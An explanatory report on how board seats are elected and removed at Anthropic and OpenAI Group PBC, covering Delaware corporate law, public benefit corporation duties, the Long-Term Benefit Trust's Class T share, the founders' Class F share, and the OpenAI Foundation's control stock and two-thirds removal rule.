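# Board voting thresholds and nomination rights in mission-driven AI companies

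## How company boards are elected, and what a trust or foundation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are American AI companies that raise money by selling shares and whose founding documents state a public purpose. In most companies, shareholders choose the board of directors, which oversees management. At Anthropic, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elects a majority of the board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs OpenAI's business. This report calls such a trust or foundation an appointing body, and the directors it picks to protect the public purpose mission-driven directors. The arrangement departs from ordinary company law at only a few points.

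### Boards, shares and votes

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, as are most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In practice, it picks and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Directors vote at meetings, which more than half of them must attend (the quorum). A majority of those present carries a decision unless the company's own documents require more. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum, and if only four attend, three can carry a decision.

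Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. The default rules, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, give each share one vote and each seat to the candidate with the most votes, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Because shareholders vote all their shares on each seat, a holder of 51% of the votes can fill every seat. A company may choose to let shareholders put all their votes for the various seats toward one candidate. Without that option, a minority of shareholders who cared about the company's public purpose could be unable to elect any directors.

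A company can divide its stock into classes with different rights. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, a class may have full, limited or no voting powers. The certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document (also called its charter), sets out each class's rights. A class might carry votes without a claim on profits, or the reverse. A class can also have the right to elect a fixed number of directors by itself, which is the right that suits a body meant to appoint directors.

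Multiple share classes are no longer unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founders usually get the extra votes. A special class held by a body with a public purpose is much rarer.

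The powers to nominate, elect and appoint a director are easy to confuse. Nominating a director means proposing a candidate, and electing one means filling the seat. At an ordinary listed company, the sitting board usually proposes a list of candidates and the shareholders vote on it. An investor may negotiate a nomination right, which is a promise that the company will propose the investor's candidate, but that candidate can still lose the vote. If one holder owns an entire class of shares that elects directors by itself, that holder can appoint those directors, because no one else's vote is needed.

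By default, holders of a majority of the voting shares can dismiss a director at any time without giving a reason, but if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can normally dismiss them only for cause. If a particular class of shareholders elected the director, only that class votes on a dismissal without cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

Four terms describe how votes add up. The examples assume 100 votes, all of them cast.

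- A simple majority is more than half: 51 votes pass a proposal.
- A supermajority is a required share above one half: with a threshold of 85%, 85 votes pass a proposal and 84 do not.
- A blocking minority is a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one: against that 85% threshold, 16 votes are enough.
- A consent right makes a decision invalid unless a named holder agrees: 99 votes in favour achieve nothing if the holder of the last one has a consent right and refuses.

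A voting threshold also depends on which shares are counted. Most shareholder decisions count only the shares present at the meeting, and a meeting is valid once a majority of the voting shares is present. If a company has 100 voting shares, 51 are enough for a valid meeting, and 26 of those can decide the matter. Changing the charter is harder. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to propose the change first, and then a majority of all outstanding voting shares to approve it. In this example, that means 51 shares must be voted in favor, regardless of how many are present.

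Two further rules in that part of the code are important for appointing bodies. If an amendment would damage the rights of one class, a majority of that class must also approve it, so the holder of a single-share class can block such amendments by default. If a charter requires a supermajority for some decision, only the same supermajority can repeal that requirement. This prevents a bare majority from repealing the requirement and then making the decision on its own.

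### What directors owe, and to whom

A person who manages something for others has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally on their behalf. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. In a traditional Delaware corporation, its ultimate purpose is to increase the value of the shareholders' stake. The duty is most demanding when directors sell control of the company. Since the *Revlon* case of 1986, directors in such sales have had to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, and judges closely examine how they do so.

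A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a different duty. Delaware has offered the form since 2013, and both Anthropic and OpenAI Group use it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance three things:

1. the financial interests of the shareholders;
2. the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
3. the specific public benefit named in the charter.

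The code does not rank or weight the three interests. Directors satisfy their duty to balance them if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and do not reach a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A PBC board could therefore hold back a profitable product because it might harm the public, and shareholders would not win a lawsuit merely by proving that the delay cost them money.

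No Delaware court ruled directly on this duty for thirteen years, until *Drakes Landing* on July 29, 2026. A private PBC needed money and took it from two existing investors as debt convertible into shares. Conversion would raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. The judge dismissed the claims and held that directors of a PBC cannot have the best price for shareholders as their only goal, even in a sale of control (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). Those three lawyers are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advises Anthropic, but another law firm, Cooley (2026), reads the ruling the same way on that point. The ruling's reach is still modest, because the shareholders complained mainly that the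 committee had not tested the market for better terms, and nobody asked the judge to rule on a board that had given up large profits for its public purpose.

The PBC form also does little to make a board pursue the public benefit. Directors owe the public no duty based on that benefit, so a member of the public cannot sue them for neglecting it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the benefit against profit, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. (In a listed company worth $100 billion, 2% would be $2 billion, so the $2 million threshold lets many more investors sue.) The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit. But the law protects an informed, unconflicted board that nearly always favours profit about as well as one that favours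 the mission.

When Anthropic announced its Trust in 2023, it conceded that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. OpenAI Group's directors also have one added constraint. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general announced that they may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. On all other issues, directors decide how to balance shareholders' interests against the public's, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

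### Why a company would give the choice away

Training advanced AI systems costs more than donors have been willing to give. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations, according to the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), whose signatories include lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. By 2019 the company expected to need billions. Investors can supply that much, but under the default rules their shares carry votes. Suppose founders own all 100 of a company's shares, and the company sells 150 new ones to investors. The investors now hold 60% of the votes and can replace the whole board at the next annual meeting. The new directors would still have to balance the three interests, but they would decide how, and they would choose the chief executive. They could also propose an amendment rewriting the company's stated purpose, which the investors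 could approve with their votes alone.

Anthropic's case for a different arrangement rests on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction to people who are not party to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they give and get, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot. Anthropic argues that the larger a company's effects on outsiders, the worse a board answerable only to shareholders will serve them, and it expects the effects of AI to be very large. It intended the Trust for rare decisions with extreme stakes, such as whether to examine a new model for catastrophic risks when a rival might reach the market first. It did not expect the Trust to get involved in everyday business, where it thinks profit and public benefit mostly coincide.

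The argument supports giving someone other than investors a say over the board, but it does not show that a handful of trustees or foundation directors will use that influence well. Anthropic itself described the Trust as an experiment that it was not ready to recommend to others.

### A trust or a foundation

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can take them to court for mismanaging it. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows such a trust even if its purpose is not charitable. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue, the trust's terms can name an "enforcer" with the power to hold the trustees to the purpose, and a court can appoint one if the terms do not. Someone with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot ask the court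 to do this. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust for Anthropic, explains that the Trust's original terms gave the power of enforcement to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough.

A nonprofit foundation is a corporation in its own right, with a board of directors and a charitable purpose. Its directors owe their duty to that purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce the duty on the public's behalf. *Not for Private Gain* gives this public enforcement as the main reason to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control. It argues that at a public benefit corporation (PBC) without such control, only shareholders could sue over how the board balances profit and public benefit, and they would have a financial motive to favor profit.

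The two bodies also differ in what they own. The Trust's share in Anthropic carries no economic rights, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with about $140 billion in shares and the rest in rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our structure* presents this as a way to align incentives, since commercial success pays for charity. But it also gives the Foundation a reason to hesitate over any decision that would lower OpenAI's value, because its own budget would shrink too. Anthropic's trustees do not face that conflict, but they have no comparable endowment, and the Trust's design leaves them reliant on the company for information and resources.

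### How the two companies got here

In 2021, Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first main round of investment. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. That year, Anthropic replaced it with the Trust and created a special share class, Class T, for the Trust to hold. The Trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then three.

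By early October 2026 the board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes four of them to the Trust, two to the common shareholders and one to investors with preferred stock. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant, so its appointees were half of the sitting directors. On June 1, Anthropic had sent regulators a confidential draft of its plan to sell shares to the public, and it filed the public version on October 26. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added a single Class F share for the November offering. A company of the seven co-founders holds that share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Holders of Class A stock, including those who buy it on the public market, share the remaining 49.9%.

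OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped their returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control. That board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and soon had to take him back. In 2024 reports described a plan to end the nonprofit's control. After outside opposition and about a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced a different structure on October 28, 2025. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, the caps on returns were removed, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through special voting rights.

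The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the new company's equity at that point, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%, but it appoints the company's whole board. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation added in 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

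| Company | Seats | Who fills them today |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of the board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through its Class T share |
| Anthropic | The other directors | A general shareholder vote: 50.1% for the co-founders' Class F share, 49.9% for Class A stock |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Every director | The OpenAI Foundation, through its control stock (OpenAI's Class N) |

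## The right to appoint directors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose Anthropic directors comes from the single share it owns in the company. The OpenAI Foundation holds similar stock in OpenAI Group, which lets it choose the entire board. The Trust can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, and other people have a say over one of those four.

### Anthropic's Class T share

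Anthropic combined the Trust's thousand Class T shares into one on September 17, 2026, Lichtenberg reports. This didn't change the Trust's power, because nobody else owns Class T stock. The share never expires and carries no vote on general shareholder business. It lets the Trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's "authorized members", according to Anthropic's prospectus. That phrase covers both filled and vacant seats. The Trust therefore keeps four of the seven seats even if it leaves one empty, but only three Class T directors can then vote.

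The Trust did not get its majority at once. Under the plan in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of Trust seats would rise as time passed and the company raised more money, and would reach a majority no later than four years after a 2023 funding round called Series C. The charter fixed the final step, from two seats to three on what was then a board of five, by a formula that readers discussed under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on LessWrong. The third seat would become available on the earlier of two dates:

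- May 24, 2027;
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total.

The funding condition was met before the May 2027 deadline, and the third seat appears to have become available in November 2024, two and a half years early. Because the eight months ran from the board's own finding, the directors at the time had some control over the timing, but they could not delay the seat past the deadline.

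The Trust gained the right to appoint directors faster than it appointed them. It chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, who joined the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who joined in May 2025. If the November 2024 date is right, the Trust could have chosen three of the five directors for about six months before Hastings joined, but it had chosen only Kreps. One complaint in the discussion of the LessWrong post was that the Trust had not filled a seat left by another director, Luke Muehlhauser.

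The board later grew to seven seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the Trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026. With seven seats, chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, could all stay. Three Trust directors on a five-seat board would have left room for only two of them.

The Trust's other two directors are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, and loops attributes the appointment to the Trust by elimination. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October.

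| Director, late October 2026 | Who elected the seat before the offering | Who elects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | General vote, with a Class F majority |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Common shareholders | General vote, with a Class F majority |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors with preferred stock | General vote, with a Class F majority |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | The Trust |
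| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust (inferred by loops) | The Trust |
| Vacant since Jay Kreps left | The Trust | The Trust |

### Anthropic's Class F share

The general shareholder vote fills the other three seats, and the co-founders control that vote. Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share immediately before its public offering closed, and it announced the closing on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). The share belongs to the Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose only initial members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic still considers him a co-founder (Dina, 2026).

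The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, however many voting shares exist. If all the Class A shares together carry 499 votes, the Class F share carries 501. If Anthropic then issued enough stock to double the Class A votes to 998, the Class F share would carry 1,002. The founders therefore keep their majority when Anthropic sells more stock, which would dilute a majority held through ordinary shares.

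Several of Anthropic's largest investors get none of the remaining 49.9% of the vote from their main holdings. Zinner puts Amazon at 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google at 13.4%. Both hold Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote on general matters. If they sell those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. The 49.9% would then be divided among more shares but would not increase.

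The offering also ended investors' right to elect their own director. Anthropic gave Series C and later investors that right when it set up the Trust in 2023, and Razavi held the seat before the offering. The general vote now fills that seat and two others, so investors as a group have no guaranteed director, and whether Razavi stays depends on the founders.

The founders need a majority among themselves to direct the Founder LLC's Class F votes. While all seven remain, four of them can fill the three seats over the objections of the other three founders and every other shareholder. If no majority forms, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if those holders divide 60 to 40 between two candidates, the Class F votes do too, and the candidate with 60% wins. Public investors therefore have a real vote only when the founders deadlock. Even then, the founders would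 probably influence the result through their Class A stock, since each of them owned about 240 million of those shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

The arrangement ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. It does not depend on the founders' wealth or shareholdings. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and keep their say. If decisions still require a majority of the members when only three founders are left, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

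The founders can also choose to end the arrangement starting ten years after the offering, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a TechCrunch report. Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders would elect the three directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, describes a switch at that point to three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would probably need more than one annual meeting to replace all three directors.

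### The designated director and the employee vote

One of the four Trust seats has a special status. Its occupant is the "designated" director, and the Trust cannot always choose that person alone. The procedure, as 凤凰网 describes it, has three steps:

1. The Trust picks someone for the designated seat, or decides to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct.
2. The board's nominating committee considers the decision and can refuse to approve it.
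3. If the committee refuses, it can pass the question to Anthropic's employees, whose vote settles it.

Employees vote through Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and let holders vote on only a few specified matters. The co-founders do not receive these shares. The check applies only to removal without cause, so the Trust can still dismiss a designated director for misconduct without these steps. The committee has no such power over the Trust's other three directors.

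The 凤凰网 summary omits the majority that employees need. Delaware's default for a vote by a single class is a majority of the shares present, but a charter can require more. The choice could matter a great deal if many employees don't vote. If employees cast 600 of 1,000 Class E votes and 350 favour the Trust's candidate, the candidate wins under a rule requiring a majority of votes present but loses under one requiring a majority of all Class E votes. Low turnout helps the Trust if there is a high threshold for overruling it, but helps the committee if the high threshold is for confirming the Trust's candidate.

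Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group can elect most of the board. KSL attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board. Because the Trust can elect a majority, the company's president may sit on the committee that can contest the Trust's choice of director.

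The Trust can fill three board seats without anyone's approval, and the founders can fill three. The seventh seat, held by the designated director, gives the Trust its majority. The Trust chooses a candidate for this seat, but a committee that includes one founder can refuse the candidate and let employees decide. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That seems right for the designated seat, but it does not follow that they can install a director of their own, since the Trust makes the initial choice and the employees vote on that choice. They also cannot use this procedure to remove the Trust's other three directors.

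Blocking a candidate may still be enough to deny the Trust a majority. If employees reject the Trust's choice for an empty seat, the seat presumably stays empty, leaving the Trust without a majority until it finds someone else. If they reject a removal, the sitting director stays. A designated director who has come to side with management could therefore keep the seat after losing the Trust's confidence, provided that the committee and the employees were content.

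There is a reasonable case for the check. A handful of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic could make a bad appointment, and employees are better placed than most outsiders to recognize one. They may also care about the company's public purpose, which is part of why some people work there. But employees depend on management for their jobs, and many have reason to care about the share price. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an employee revolt and investor pressure preceded Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, four days after its board had dismissed him. Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote in a dispute over the designated seat, which OpenAI's employees did not have in 2023, and they would probably not be loyal only to the Trust in such a dispute.

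The Trust may also have accepted limits by contract. In early October, loops found references in Anthropic's charter to a "Voting Agreement" to which the Trust appeared to be a party. The agreement was not public then, and loops suggested it might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in particular ways. The charter alone would not reveal such an obligation, because a shareholder who owns the only share that elects a director can still promise someone else, in a separate contract, how to vote it.

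### OpenAI's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation's right is much simpler. The Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group. (Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated and carries no general vote.) There was no phase-in, and neither employees nor a committee of the company's board can send an appointment to another group for a vote. Microsoft and the other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they have a limited power to remove them.

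A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, which in corporate governance usually means that they are not employees of the company and have no significant business relationship with it. This rule prevents the Foundation from filling most of the board with the company's executives, but it does not give any other shareholder a seat. It also does not require directors to be committed to the company's public purpose, so an independent director could be very cautious about AI risk or hardly interested in it.

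Most members of the OpenAI Foundation's board also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors mostly appoint themselves. A Foundation director who votes on whether to keep the company's board may be voting on their own seat. The overlap makes disagreement between the two boards unlikely, but it also gives the Foundation little independence from the people it appoints.

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have a say in who sits on OpenAI Group's board because they are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which holds the right to appoint the company's directors. They attend the company's own board meetings only as observers, without a vote. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in 2026. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, serving until April 2024.

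### What an empty seat costs

The Trust's four directors can outvote the other three, but a single vacancy among them would leave the board tied at three to three. Under the charter that loops examined in October, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the offering, Dario Amodei's side would win those tied votes.

Vacancies affect meetings too. Four Trust directors would be enough for a quorum if all the others stayed away, but three would not.

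If the Trust delays filling a seat, other shareholders would not normally gain the right to fill it. Under Delaware's default rule, when a particular class elects a director, the remaining directors elected by that class can fill a vacancy. The rule sets no deadline, so the Trust does not lose its claim by delaying, but the seat can stay empty for a long time. Kreps's seat had been empty for about five months by late October, while Anthropic prepared its offering and rewrote the rules for electing its board. The delay may have had an innocent explanation, since few people have the right experience and no conflicting business interests. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest.

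A vacancy at OpenAI Group has no comparable effect, because the Foundation has appointed all the remaining directors. The Foundation may lose a useful expert or find it harder to keep a majority of independent directors, but no rival group gains influence over the board.

The two rights also give the appointing bodies different powers over a chief executive. At Anthropic, four Trust directors acting together could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but they could not remove him from the board. His seat depends on the general vote, so he could remain a director with the founders' support. At OpenAI, the Foundation controls both the chief executive's job, through the directors it appoints, and his board seat, through its own stock.

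A right to appoint every director is easier to use, but it leaves fewer people who can object when the holder makes a mistake. The three Anthropic directors whom the Trust did not appoint can openly oppose its choices. At OpenAI Group, a director who objects to the Foundation's choices is criticizing the body that decides whether to reappoint them, and often their own colleagues on both boards.

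## The power to remove directors, and who shares it

The body that appoints directors cannot tell them how to vote. Delaware law expects directors to use their own judgment, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus denies the Long-Term Benefit Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. An appointing body that dislikes what its directors are doing can advise them, wait for their terms to end, or dismiss them. Only dismissal has an immediate effect. If someone else can also dismiss the directors, they have a reason to heed that person too.

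A director may avoid an unpopular vote for fear of losing their seat. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 left the board when he returned, as Stokel-Walker recalls, even though no shareholder had the right to remove them. Shareholders of OpenAI Group now have that right, though it is hard to use.

### Delaware's default rule

By default, Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporate code lets shareholders remove a director, or the whole board, with or without cause by majority vote. This requires a majority of all the shares that can vote on directors, including those whose owners do not take part. Cause means serious misconduct or neglect, so a disagreement over whether to release an AI model would not normally qualify.

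The code makes two exceptions. One protects a director whom minority shareholders elected by putting all their votes toward a single candidate; otherwise the majority could remove that director the day after the election. The other covers staggered boards, which divide directors into groups whose terms end in different years. On a nine-seat board with three groups, three seats come up each year, so a shareholder who wins every contest still needs two annual meetings to gain a majority. Removal without cause would let that shareholder skip the wait, so by default directors on a staggered board can be removed only for cause.

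Companies have tried to make removal harder than this, and the leading case is *Frechter v. Zier*. Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, had a bylaw that required two-thirds of its voting stock to remove a director. A shareholder sued in February 2016 and won in January 2017, according to *Frechter v. Zier*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. The code lets a majority remove directors, but under Nutrisystem's bylaw even holders of 60% could not. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Invalidates Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw* notes that section 141(k), unlike some other parts of the code, does not expressly allow companies to choose a different rule.

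*Doubling Down on “Plain Language”* (Reder and Onyeador, 2017) explains that the decision built on *In re VAALCO Energy*. In that case, the court rejected a rule allowing directors to be removed only for cause at a company that had neither a staggered board nor cumulative voting, which helps minority shareholders elect directors.

*Frechter* does not necessarily endanger OpenAI's two-thirds rule. Nutrisystem had put its supermajority requirement only in its bylaws, the internal rules that rank below the certificate of incorporation. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) treats the opinion as guidance on which supermajority rules must appear in the certificate, and OpenAI's rule is in its certificate. Nutrisystem's rule also took a power away from a simple majority of shareholders. A simple majority at OpenAI Group would probably not have had that power anyway, because by default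 only the class that elected a director can vote to remove that director without cause. The Foundation owns all of that class, OpenAI's Class N stock. OpenAI's two-thirds rule therefore appears to give other shareholders a power they would not have had by default.

### Two ways to remove an OpenAI director

The certificate's Article V sets out the rule, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes. The statement comes from the campaign behind the open letter of the same name. A director of OpenAI Group can lose the seat in either of two ways:

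- the Foundation's board votes to remove the director;
- two-thirds of the company's shareholders vote to remove the director.

Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months, but the Foundation could replace every director at once.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records OpenAI's commitments to the state, fits this account. It gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors but only "the power and authority" to remove them. OpenAI says on its website that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but doesn't mention the shareholders' vote.

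Removing a director also takes less effort for the Foundation than for other shareholders. The Foundation needs one vote of its own board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board. Other shareholders have to organize a vote of the company's owners and win it by a wide margin.

### How many votes two-thirds requires

The Foundation is itself a large shareholder, which makes two-thirds harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose the Foundation holds a fraction *f* of the votes and opposes a removal. Everyone else holds 1 − *f*. To reach two-thirds of the total, the supporters need this share of the votes outside the Foundation:

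(2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*)

The Foundation's stake, *f*, was 26% in October 2025. At that level, the others hold 74% of the votes and need about 90% of those to reach 66.7% of the total.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Votes held by others | Share of the others' votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 33.3% | Less than 66.7% | Impossible |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 26% | 74% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 83% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% |
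| 0% | 100% | 67% |

With 26% of the votes, the Foundation cannot block a removal alone. It needs allies with a little over 7% of all votes, or about a tenth of the votes it does not hold.

Microsoft would be the most valuable ally in a removal vote that the Foundation opposed. It held roughly 27% in October 2025, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If all of those other holders voted to remove a director, they would still fall about 20 percentage points short without Microsoft or the Foundation. With Microsoft, they would need about 84% of their own votes. Microsoft can therefore block any removal that the Foundation opposes, but it cannot carry one without broad support from the other holders.

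These stakes have since shrunk. Microsoft reported an interest of about 25% in its annual report for the year to June 2026, after OpenAI issued more stock to other investors. If the new stock diluted the Foundation at the same rate, the Foundation would now hold about 24%, and removing a director against its wishes would take about 88% of the other votes. Microsoft's position would be the same, since the remaining holders would have about 51%.

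Starting from the October 2025 stakes, OpenAI Group would have to issue new voting stock equal to about 59% of its existing stock, all of it to holders other than the Foundation and Microsoft, before those holders could reach two-thirds of the vote on their own. The Foundation's stake could also grow. It holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

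All of these figures are based on the assumption that voting power is proportional to ownership, which may be only roughly true. The published percentages measure equity, and Microsoft calculates its stake as if its investment had already converted into ordinary stock. Not For Private Gain counts the Foundation's 26% in a removal vote, which suggests that the Foundation can vote its ordinary shares alongside the other stockholders.

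Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue stock that votes on the election of directors, except when it issues Class B common stock as part of an acquisition. That exception would be pointless if Class B stock had no vote concerning directors. Since the Foundation alone appoints them, the Class B vote may well be the vote on removal. If so, the Foundation could refuse to let a funding round dilute its share of that vote, although refusing might cost the company money it needs. But the company could still dilute that share without the Foundation's approval by paying for an acquisition in Class B stock.

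Low turnout would also help the Foundation. If the rule requires two-thirds of all voting shares, not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. If it requires only two-thirds of the votes cast, the Foundation's 26% counts for more as turnout falls, and it could block a removal alone once holders of more than 22% of the shares stayed away. A private company with a few large investors might still produce a 90% vote in a crisis. If OpenAI Group listed its shares, ownership would spread among many people who never vote, and 90% would be close to unreachable.

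### Does sharing the power weaken the Foundation?

Not For Private Gain argues that any power of shareholders to dismiss directors reduces the Foundation's control, even with the one-third limit. Shareholders could vote out directors who they think care too much about the charitable mission. Without the limit, they could dismiss each new director immediately, which would make the Foundation's right to appoint directors almost worthless.

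The other shareholders' power to remove directors is limited because they cannot choose the replacements. OpenAI Group's board had seven members after the restructuring, so the limit on removals would let these shareholders remove two in a year. If they removed the two most cautious directors, the Foundation could appoint two equally cautious people the same day, and the shareholders would have to wait before trying again. Unless the certificate forbids it, the Foundation could even reappoint the same two directors.

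This reply is strong on who controls the board, because removals could change the majority only if the Foundation were slow to replace directors or chose replacements to please the shareholders. It does less to protect individual directors, who would lose their jobs even though the Foundation kept the seats. A director who wanted to stay might soften a position that had angered Microsoft and the other large investors. The Foundation might also prefer candidates who seemed unlikely to come into conflict with those investors, and neither effect would leave any public trace.

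At the Foundation's current stake, though, the threat is remote. A director would have to alienate the holders of nearly nine-tenths of the other votes, and someone that unpopular would probably be under heavy pressure even if shareholders had no formal power. The threat would be more serious if the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, because about three-quarters of the other votes would then be enough.

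Giving the Foundation sole power to remove directors would also be risky, because rights that protect a mission from investors can equally protect the people in charge. Not For Private Gain notes that if most of the Foundation's directors came to put the company first, their power over the board would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The statement cites a February 2025 report in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly as a defense against an unwanted takeover bid by Elon Musk.

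Investors have no particular reason to dismiss a director for neglecting the mission, so a shareholder vote is a poor remedy. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a better one. The Foundation's directors owe a duty to the mission when they decide which company directors to keep, so an attorney general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove someone who was undermining the mission. The attorney general would first have to learn of the failure, then show that keeping the director was a breach of duty and not just a debatable choice.

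### Removal at Anthropic

Anthropic's shareholders have no equivalent of OpenAI's two-thirds vote. Before the share offering, loops found no clause in the company's certificate that let other shareholders override the Trust. According to the October prospectus, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" its directors. The known exception is the designated director, whose removal without cause can end in an employee vote.

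Anthropic's co-founders could also try to remove one of the Trust's directors by alleging misconduct, if the company's certificate keeps Delaware's default for removal with cause. The state's rule that only the electing class may vote applies to removal without cause. Removal with cause requires, by default, a majority of all the shares that vote on directors, and the co-founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote. The founders would need real evidence, because the director could challenge the removal in court. The Trust would presumably fill the seat afterward, as the Foundation would at OpenAI.

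The founders have much greater power over the other three directors. As long as the board is not staggered, a majority of the general vote can normally remove those directors at any time, and the founders hold that majority alone. Yasmin Razavi, who held the investors' seat before the offering, therefore needs the founders' support to stay on the board between elections as well as to be reelected.

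Dario and Daniela Amodei are two of the seven members of the founders' company. The others are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of those five would be a majority and could vote both siblings off the board over their objections.

All this changes once the Class F share is gone and Anthropic's board is staggered, with three groups that KSL describes as similar in size. If each group contains one of the three directors whom shareholders elect, shareholders will need three annual meetings to replace all three. Under the default rule, they will not be able to speed this up by removing directors without cause.

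Large American companies have mostly moved away from staggered boards this century and now tend to elect the whole board every year, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders on matters such as executive pay. Staggered boards were once a popular defense against hostile takeovers, because a buyer who acquired most of the stock still had to wait to control the board.

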